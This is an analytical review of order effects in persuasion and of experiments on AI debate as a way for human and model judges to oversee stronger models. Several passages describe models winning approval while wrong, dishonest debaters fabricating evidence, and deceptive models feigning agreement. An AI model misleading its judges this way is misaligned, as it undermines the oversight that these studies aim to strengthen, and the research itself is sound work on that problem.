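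Damaska proposed filming a staged event, showing it to witnesses, having them testify under each procedure, and comparing the judges' findings with the film. Later experiments carried out part of this plan, using a filmed fight and students playing lawyers and witnesses. A week after the fight, witnesses who had been interviewed by a partisan lawyer gave testimony that leaned toward that lawyer's client. The opposing lawyer may therefore have to correct testimony that the adversary procedure itself has biased.

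### The first word and the last

The 1972 experiment also varied which side the students heard first, and the side they heard last had more influence. This is a frame shift because it helps the last speaker whether or not that speaker is right. A procedure with one advocate avoids this problem, but a procedure with two must put one of them first unless both present at the same time.

Psychologists call an advantage for the first speaker a primacy effect and an advantage for the last a recency effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, some persuasion studies after the Second World War found primacy effects, some found recency effects, and others found neither.

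Miller and Campbell's *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959) showed that timing could explain much of this confusion. They used the transcript of a real lawsuit over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited it into one block of material supporting the plaintiff and another supporting the defendant. Some people received the two blocks back to back, and others received them a week apart. The researchers asked for opinions either immediately after the second block or a week later.

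| Time between the two sides | Opinion given straight away | Opinion given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | No clear advantage | First side gains |
| One week | Last side gains | No clear advantage |

Their explanation begins with forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. Suppose a speech has an influence of 1 when people hear it, 1/2 after a week and 1/3 after two weeks. If people hear two speeches a week apart and decide right after the second, the second has twice the influence of the first. If they wait another week to decide, the influences are 1/2 and 1/3, so the second speech's lead shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.17.

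Forgetting can't explain why the first side gained when people heard both blocks together and decided a week later, because both blocks were then equally old. Miller and Campbell therefore also assumed that whatever people hear first leaves a somewhat more lasting impression. Soon after the second block, its freshness hides this advantage.

### Why the same two arguments can give different beliefs

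Order can matter even if nobody forgets anything. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed that people adjust their current belief as each new piece of evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on where they start. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises it less.

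In a simple version of the model, *S* is the current belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An argument in favour has strength *a* and an argument against has strength *b*, also between 0 and 1. The updating rules are

after an argument in favour: new belief = *S* + *a*(1 − *S*)

after an argument against: new belief = *S* − *bS*.

An argument in favour thus closes a fixed fraction of the distance to certainty, and an argument against removes a fixed fraction of the belief that is there. (The full model also has two constants for how sensitive a person is to each kind of evidence, which are set to 1 here.)

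Suppose a judge starts at 0.50 and hears two arguments of strength 0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Against, then in favour | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The judge hears the same arguments in both rows, but ends up doubting the claim in the first and believing it in the second. The argument against the claim lowers the belief by 0.48 when the belief has risen to 0.80, but by only 0.30 when it comes first.

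The order would make no difference under the usual rules of probability. The first argument raised the judge's belief from 0.50 to 0.80, which multiplied the odds by four. An equally strong argument on the other side should divide the odds by four and return the belief to 0.50.

If the argument in favour comes last, the final belief is *S*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *a*. If it comes first, the final belief is *S*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *a*(1 − *b*). The difference is *a* × *b*, here 0.36, whatever the judge believed at the start. Two weak arguments of strength 0.2 would give a difference of only 0.04. Under this model, making both advocates more persuasive makes the order matter more, even if they remain equally matched. Adding a second round, in the same order and with equally strong arguments, increases the difference to about 0.42.

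*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found the predicted advantage for the latest item when the evidence conflicted. The advantage was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted despite training meant to help people understand the task. So teaching judges about the effect may not be enough to prevent it.

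Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that the last item carries more weight when people revise their belief after every item. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues tested the model with experts and described this procedure, in which people give a probability after each piece of information. When people give one answer at the end of a short and simple series, the model predicts that the first item carries more weight. In the test that Irving and colleagues proposed for debates, judges state their opinion after every turn, so a judge who moves toward the last speaker may be doing so partly because of the repeated questions.

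The first speaker sometimes has the advantage. In a 2026 experiment with AI debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### Frames that arrive days apart

In a political campaign, one side's frame may reach people long before the other's. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, gives the example of American health care reform, where opponents warned of "socialized medicine" and supporters tried to counter by talking about affordable choices. A voter might hear the first frame months before the second.

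Chong and Druckman (2010) studied this in two experiments, reported in *Dynamic Public Opinion*. In the first, they asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One frame emphasised fighting terrorism and the other emphasised civil liberties. They varied the order and timing of the frames.

When people saw opposing frames together, the frames offset each other, as in earlier experiments. When days or weeks separated the frames, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The same two frames therefore led to different opinions depending on when people saw them. The finding that opposing frames cancel thus applies only when people have both in mind.

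The exceptions were people who thought about each message and formed an opinion as they read it. Their opinions were more stable, and the earlier message kept more of its influence. The passage of time probably explains the apparent conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, in which people who update as they go favour the latest item. In a single sitting, people still remember the first argument when the second arrives. After two weeks they may have forgotten it, but those who formed an opinion at the time can remember that opinion.

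In their 2013 working paper *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman concluded that when and how often a side should reply depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend the position they took after the first frame, so a late reply may not persuade them. People with weaker opinions are easier to persuade at the last moment, but their minds can be changed again just as easily.

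Repeating the first frame can make it last in much the same way. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, ran an experiment that showed people frames about health care policy over several weeks. Those who repeatedly saw the early frame stuck with it and rejected later ones. So did people who saw it once but could then choose what else to read, apparently because they picked articles that agreed with it. Most voters can choose what they read, so the latest frame may have less of an advantage outside experiments in which researchers decide what everyone sees.

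Resisting a new frame is no better evidence of good judgment than accepting it, because none of these policies had a correct answer. People whose opinions stayed stable may have been holding on to a sound opinion or to the first thing they read.

### Remedies for order effects

One remedy is for both advocates to submit their statements at the same time. In an ordinary exchange, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody gets to answer, and simultaneous submission removes this advantage, which has nothing to do with memory. It also prevents the long gap that gave the latest frame its advantage in Chong and Druckman's experiments. But a judge still has to read one statement first, and the students in the 1972 experiment favoured the last side even though they heard both in one session. Printing the statements side by side, so that the judge can go back and compare them, would probably help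 more than simultaneous submission alone.

Advocates who write at the same time can't respond to each other until the next round, and neither can answer a falsehood in the other's final submission. If debate is valuable because opponents expose each other's errors, a format with fewer replies loses some of that value.

Researchers usually deal with order effects by having half the judges hear one side first and half hear the other first. This prevents either side from benefiting from the order on average, and comparing the two halves shows how large the effect is, but the order still affects each judge. In the example with two arguments of strength 0.6, every judge who hears the supporting argument last ends at 0.68 and says yes, and every judge who hears it first ends at 0.32 and says no. The randomly assigned order therefore decides each verdict, and half the judges are right whatever the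 correct answer is. Similarly, judges who are right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other would average 52%, but the 22-point gap would remain.

Swapping is more useful when several judges decide one case together. If half the judges hear each order and the panel averages their beliefs before giving a verdict, 0.68 and 0.32 become 0.50, the belief that the two arguments should have produced. A simple vote would ignore the strength of the judges' beliefs and produce a tie. An AI judge, unlike a person, can hear a case afresh in the opposite order, provided that the second reading starts without any memory of the first. If its two verdicts differ, the people relying on it at least learn that the order determined the verdict.

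Delaying the verdict is a less reliable way to reduce order effects. In Miller and Campbell's experiment, waiting a week removed the last side's advantage when the two sides had spoken a week apart. But when they had spoken back to back, neither side had a clear advantage until the delay gave one to the first side. Most trials and debates are closer to the back-to-back arrangement. Waiting also gives people time to forget the evidence, which could make them less accurate even where it makes them less sensitive to order.

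Some courts have settled for choosing which side benefits from the speaking order. Damaska notes that in continental trials the defence must give its closing argument last. Where speaking order affects the verdict, this can be a reasonable policy if convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. It would be hard to justify for an ordinary factual question, where there is no reason to favour either answer.

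## Whether AI debates lead human judges to the correct answer

Experiments on debates between AI systems usually use questions with documented answers, unlike most experiments on political frames and court procedure, so researchers can count how many judges answer correctly. Some researchers also ask what each judge thinks before the debate starts.

### Early experiments and hidden evidence

The first results came from Parrish and colleagues, who in 2022 gave people hard reading-comprehension questions with short arguments for opposing answers. Neither one round of arguments nor two made people more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues.

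A year later, Michael and colleagues reported a benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. The judge could see only the short passages the debaters chose to quote, which the website marked as genuine.

Judges decided when to stop the debate. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge whose confidence in the right answer rose from 80% to 90% gained 0.17 points, slightly more than the 0.15-point penalty for three extra rounds. The penalty discouraged judges from waiting until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

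Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which a single debater had twice the space to defend an answer picked at random. The judges couldn't know the plot, so with no help they would have been right about half the time. A single debater therefore raised their accuracy by about 24 points, despite lying in half the sessions, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10. Much of the first gain probably came from genuine quotations, which a lying debater could select but not alter.

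The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers started the debates in February 2023 but did not design the consultancies until June. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) then used language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, as Khan and colleagues had also found. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. These experiments did not establish whether debate would help people judge real-world facts on which they already have opinions.

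### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They could not settle these claims from their general beliefs alone. For example, someone who believes that masks work may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

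In each debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one for the claim and the other against it. The judge could question either copy after each round. In each consultancy, one copy defended a randomly chosen side and answered the judge's questions. The models could cite reference material in both procedures. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session, and the researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

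| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues describe the 15.2 points as an improvement for mainstream judges. The figure is the difference between these judges' accuracy after debate and their accuracy after consultancy. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points during debate, and most of the remaining difference arose because consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points.

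Sceptics gained 7.0 points during debate, almost the same as mainstream judges. The gap between debate and consultancy was smaller for sceptics because consultancy also made them more accurate, and that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The experiment also doesn't establish that debate has a bigger advantage for one group than for the other, because the difference between the groups was not significant in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.13).

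The overall rise in accuracy during debate is better supported. The percentages imply that judges went from wrong to right in 74 sessions and from right to wrong in 43. Each judge assessed several claims, so the sessions are not fully independent, but the imbalance is large.

After debate, judges were also better at knowing when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

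A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges' confidence ratings after consultancy scored worse than that, so they were worse than no information. Ratings after debate were better, but a judge who always claimed to be 70% sure, the average accuracy after debate, would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident under both procedures, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

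It is less clear that people improved because the models opposed each other. In each round, judges read turns from two advocates in a debate but only one in a consultancy. The researchers used language models to classify the persuasion strategies and found that advocates cited conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43 to 56% of consultancies. Judges might have done just as well after reading the same evidence without any argument.

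### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were likely to have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. Each of their 507 participants took part in one of five conditions. One group read a debate and answered the question it was about, while a second read a debate and answered a related question. A third group questioned a single consultant. The last two groups went on from a debate to a discussion, either with other people or with two language models. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

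The researchers first asked people to choose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They wanted about half to hold the false belief, so if one belief was too common in a condition, they randomly removed some of the people who held it. They then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and given up. A false general belief made the wrong specific answer more attractive.

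Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were correct before and 53 (57.6%) were correct after. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The researchers report p = .028 for the improvement after correcting for multiple tests. In consultancy, 41 of 80 people (51.3%) were correct before and 39 (48.8%) were correct after.

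### How much of the gain is movement toward chance

Someone who guesses at random between two answers will be right half the time. The debate group started below that, partly because the researchers had included so many people with false beliefs. The first 8.7 points of the group's 16.3-point gain only brought it up to 50%. Debate could have produced those 8.7 points by making misled people unsure, without showing anyone which answer was right.

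The final score does not rule out guessing. If all 92 people had guessed, a score at least as far from 50% as 53 correct answers would occur about 18% of the time. People who started with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, but were still wrong more often than right. They account for 11 of the 15 additional correct answers.

Two other facts suggest that people did more than guess again. If debate had only made them unsure, those who started with the true general belief should have become less accurate, moving down toward 50%. Instead, they went from 61.7% to 70.2%, though that is only four more people. Random second guesses should also change right and wrong answers equally often. The counts for both experiments with people, worked out from the published percentages, show how far each procedure departed from that:

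| Experiment and procedure | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After debates, people were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. In the smaller experiment, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Consultancy corrected wrong answers just as often as debate did, but debate did better in both experiments because far fewer people gave up right answers.

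People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and gave a verdict before they talked to anyone. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) afterwards. Guessing would rarely produce a final score that high (p is about 0.002, treating each person as independent). The larger sample is therefore better evidence than the headline result that debate can take people past chance. It also suggests a gain of about 10 points rather than 16, because the original 92 had started unusually low.

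The direct comparison with consultancy gives weaker evidence. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such small groups (p ≈ 0.29). With all 324 debate readers, p is still above 0.1. Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy gives a larger difference of 18.8 points, with p about 0.03 before correction for multiple tests. However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started 10 points lower. Three-fifths of the consultancy group began with the true general belief, compared with about half of the debate group.

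People in the consultancy condition questioned the adviser themselves, while people in the debate condition read a finished exchange, so the presence of an opponent was not the only difference between the two procedures.

### Related questions, confidence and voting

In one condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, after a debate about the 1970s ban, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should do better on this question too.

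Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the second score was not significantly above chance, and the second question may have been easier. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two debate conditions, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but this experiment is too small to establish that. The plausible range for the difference between the conditions ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large loss is also possible.

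Judges became more confident after both debate and consultancy. Their confidence rose most in consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, more confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Among all those who read a debate, including those who also took part in a discussion, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts. Someone using debate could accept the confident verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest, but about a quarter of the confident ones would probably be wrong.

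Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and worked out how each panel would have voted. The majority vote was correct in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would have a correct majority 63% of the time, so simple voting helped about as much as expected. But when most of a panel had started with the false general belief, its majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

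Discussing the question after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. Among participants who discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose by 5 points. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion with two language models, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

All these results depend on the researchers' answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, using sources such as NASA, and did not ask specialists to check them. Some statements need interpretation, such as the general statement, counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ. The tasks also had a simple structure, since people needed facts they did not know rather than a long chain of reasoning.

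### Why the same debates did not reliably help model judges

Developers would also like to use AI judges, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the debates to several models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

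These models started out much more accurate than people, probably because their training data already contained the facts. A debate could tell them little that was new, but could still talk them out of a correct answer. To make the task harder, the researchers instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4 depended on the procedure:

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
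|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

In a debate, the model could always find an argument for the side it had started on, and its answers moved slightly further in that direction. With only one adviser, it tended to defer to the adviser. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either procedure, so averaging the two rows hides both patterns. GPT-5.2 also became more accurate after debates when it had the true belief, but its accuracy with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, became more accurate with either belief, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

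It is hard to know how well these results apply to changing a real belief. Models were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it for good reasons, so a model that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues had better results with simulated people. They gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The model may already have known more about COVID-19, so its higher score doesn't show that it was better at evaluating a debate.

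### What a comparison with consultancy proves

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because its adviser is wrong about half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human approval, which can teach a model to sound right even when it is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues' figures for their consultancies show how people respond to such an adviser. Each pair of numbers gives the share of judges who held the adviser's answer before and after the adviser defended it.

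| Judges | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.9% → 83.9% | 39.1% → 62.6% |
| Mainstream | 63.0% → 86.1% | 36.1% → 71.4% |
| Sceptical | 60.9% → 81.8% | 42.3% → 53.2% |

Across all judges, the adviser gained 22 points of support when right and 23 when wrong, so the shift was almost entirely a framing effect. Mainstream judges moved further toward wrong advisers than toward right ones, which explains why their accuracy fell, while sceptics did the opposite.

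Judges were correct 83.9% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37.4% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, so the result depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. Suppose the adviser were right 90% of the time and judges followed it at the same rates as before. Judges would then be correct in 0.9 × 83.9% + 0.1 × 37.4% of cases, or about 79%, compared with 70.1% with debate. The two procedures would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, because real judges might trust a reliable adviser more than this. Still, "debate beats consultancy" is a finding about unreliable advisers, and someone with a mostly accurate assistant might lose accuracy by replacing it with a debate.

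The comparison tests the worst case, so it doesn't measure how much people would gain from debate in ordinary use. The worst case is still worth testing, because nobody knows how accurate an adviser is on questions that nobody can check. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions may be right much less often on those, and a model trained to win approval would make its mistakes where people can't see them.

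*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises a different objection, that an adviser who has to defend an answer it would never have given is an artificial baseline for debate. A fairer comparison is with open consultancy, in which the adviser works out its own answer and argues for it.

The experiments with people also lack a group that reads the facts without any advocacy, which would show whether the benefit comes from the information or from hearing opposing advocates. Rahman and colleagues could have given some judges the reference material with no advocates, and Carro and colleagues could have given some a short factual summary. An experimenter who knows the answers can write such a summary. In practice, there may be no trustworthy summary of a question that only an AI system can answer, which is why researchers are interested in debate.

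Judges' answers before the session are a partial substitute for a group that hears no arguments. They show where people started, but not how they would have answered after thinking about the question for another 10 minutes. Another useful group would read two advisers who argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. This is the debate version of dual frames, and it would separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. So far, only experiments with AI models as judges have made this comparison.

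### What the second advocate has to know

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the one-sided comparison, the proposer argued without a critic.

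The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of them that the judge labelled "correct" with the share of its "correct" labels that were right. The researchers computed the same kind of score for incorrect solutions and averaged the two, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' explanations to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

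| Judge and task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these three cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. In the other two cases, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also did less of its own checking when there was a critic, and instead summarised the disagreement, treating the arguments as evidence.

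A critic therefore has to know something the judge doesn't, and the judge has to test what the critic says. The early experiments met the first condition by giving debaters a text the judge couldn't see, but superior skill can apparently meet it too. The effects of the two conditions are hard to separate from each other or from general ability, because there were only five pairs of models, and the three more capable pairs met both conditions while the other two met neither.

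The judge did as well after seeing only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement as it did after a full debate with rebuttals, and it gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, the judge still did worse with two independent consultants than with a debate. The benefit came from an independent check by a critic free to disagree, which takes much less work than a debate. This is evidence against the idea that judges need a long exchange of replies to find the truth, at least when they are not also training the debaters. Rebuttals may still matter during training, when expecting a reply could discourage a model from making false claims.

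We can't tell from this experiment whether people are more like the judges that checked or those that deferred. A person who can't follow a programming argument has little choice but to treat it as testimony.

### Reducing a disagreement to a checkable point

If the judge has trouble following two opposing cases, the advocates could narrow their disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. Their procedure works as follows:

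1. Two models answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, then keeps it or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

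The researchers compared this with a debate in which both models had to keep defending their first answers. They used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

| Help given to the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two consultants, answering alone | 64.6% |

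The large gap between the judge's scores with no help and with debate is misleading. Without help, the judge had to choose among all the options in a multiple-choice question. The debaters narrowed these to two, one of which was right, and the judge then did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Two independent consultants did better than debaters who could reply to each other, so rebuttal seems to have made things worse in this experiment. A likely reason is that the debaters could not concede. One of them always had to keep defending a wrong answer, even if the other had made a convincing case against it, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution.

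Disagreement resolution did best of the procedures, but the judge rarely had to resolve a disagreement. In one set of results covering nearly all the questions, the two models reached agreement on 607 and left only 12 for the judge to settle. The judge accepted all but two of the agreed answers, so the score depended almost entirely on whether the model with the right answer persuaded the other or gave in. The experiment therefore barely tested whether a judge can settle a hard question by checking its crux.

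The procedure also did slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant. A user might not know in advance which consultant is better, though a record of past answers could show it. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges, debate did better by about 3 to 4 points, perhaps because those judges could follow the conflicting arguments.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. This assumption avoids the problem that debate was meant to solve, since a dishonest model could pretend to be persuaded or refuse to admit that it was wrong. When the models reach agreement, the judge could also miss mistakes that a debate would have revealed. Because the procedure starts only when two models disagree, it can't catch an error that both make at the start.

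## What happens when debaters argue more persuasively

Training models to win debates will make them more persuasive for whichever answer they defend. Optimists expect the honest side to gain more because it has better material, while sceptics expect the dishonest side to gain at least as much. One test is to improve both debaters in the same way and see whether judges become more accurate.

### Choosing the arguments that judges like best

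Khan and colleagues ran this test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like Michael and colleagues, they asked about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, and the software marked any quotation that matched the story. Each debater had 150 words a round and a lone consultant had 300, so judges read about the same amount either way.

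To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, often 16. A second model then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. This model couldn't read the story either, so it could choose only by how convincing the arguments looked.

With the best of 16 versions, judges reached these levels of accuracy:

| Help given to the judge | People | Model judge |
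|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. Human judges gained 10 points from hearing a second advocate, the same difference that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. However, the researchers chose these 21 judges from 30 people after weeks of practice, keeping those who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

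The people judged only highly persuasive debaters, so their 88% can't show whether the extra persuasiveness helped. For that, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill, with a model as the judge. They rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, giving each one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *d* is the first rating minus the second, the system predicts that when a debater argues against a copy of itself,

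accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

This is the earlier log-odds model on a different scale. If better arguments added 100 points to both ratings, neither *d* nor accuracy would change. But in the tournament, *d* was larger for the more persuasive debaters, meaning they had a bigger advantage when they defended the right answer. Judges were also more accurate in debates between copies of them. By this formula, the model judge's 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points.

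The debaters' use of evidence may explain this. Stronger debaters quoted more text that appeared in the story and invented fewer quotations. The judge could see which quotations the software had verified, and a true answer usually has more passages to support it. A selection process that did not use the correct answers could therefore still favour them. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need a way of verifying evidence, because without one a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is true.

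### Why a lone consultant gets worse

The same selection process had the opposite effect on consultancy. As consultants became better at persuading the model judge, its verdicts became less accurate, because selection improved consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

Part of the reason may be that consultants arguing for the right answer had little room to improve. Accuracy in consultancy depends on how much more often the judge agrees with right consultants than with wrong ones. If half the consultants are right, a judge who agrees with all of them is correct half the time. A judge who agrees with 90% of right consultants and 70% of wrong ones is correct 60% of the time. If selection raises these figures to 94% and 86%, accuracy falls to 54%. In a debate the judge can't agree with both sides, so if both improve equally, their gains cancel.

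Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training on human approval, which had already made them good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones. Choosing among 16 attempts gave the models a chance to find deceptive arguments they would not usually have produced.

The decline also depends on how readily the judge agrees with the consultant. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the judge in the earlier experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They used past human verdicts to train a judge that was less inclined to agree. With this judge, training consultants to be more persuasive had no clear effect on accuracy. The same kind of training improved accuracy in debate, so debate still did better, but the result suggests that a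 more persuasive consultant doesn't always make a judge less accurate.

Training models to be honest also limits what the debate results can show. Some debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues revised their instructions and chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this. If the correct side's advantage comes partly from its opponent's reluctance to lie, the advantage might disappear if the opponent lacked that reluctance. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. However, reluctance doesn't explain well why the advantage grew. Selection should have discarded most concessions, since they rarely persuade a judge, and that would have helped the wrong side.

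### Seeing both cases or hearing them answered

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates, whereas selecting the best of several arguments leaves the model unchanged. During training, the small model wrote pairs of speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each one, and learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The training did not use information about which answers were correct.

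Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, and afterwards it won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance given the 433 questions and repeated debates. This is encouraging, but it is a small gain for such a large improvement in debating skill.

Arnesen and colleagues also examined why debate has an advantage over consultancy by adding the features of debate one at a time. In the simplest procedure, the judge heard a single consultant. In the second, it heard a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and gives B a 60% chance after hearing B's. The second verdict leaves A with 40%, so A averages 60% and wins. In the third procedure, the judge read both cases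 together, but neither consultant had seen the other's. The fourth was a full debate, in which each side could reply.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate with replies | 77% |

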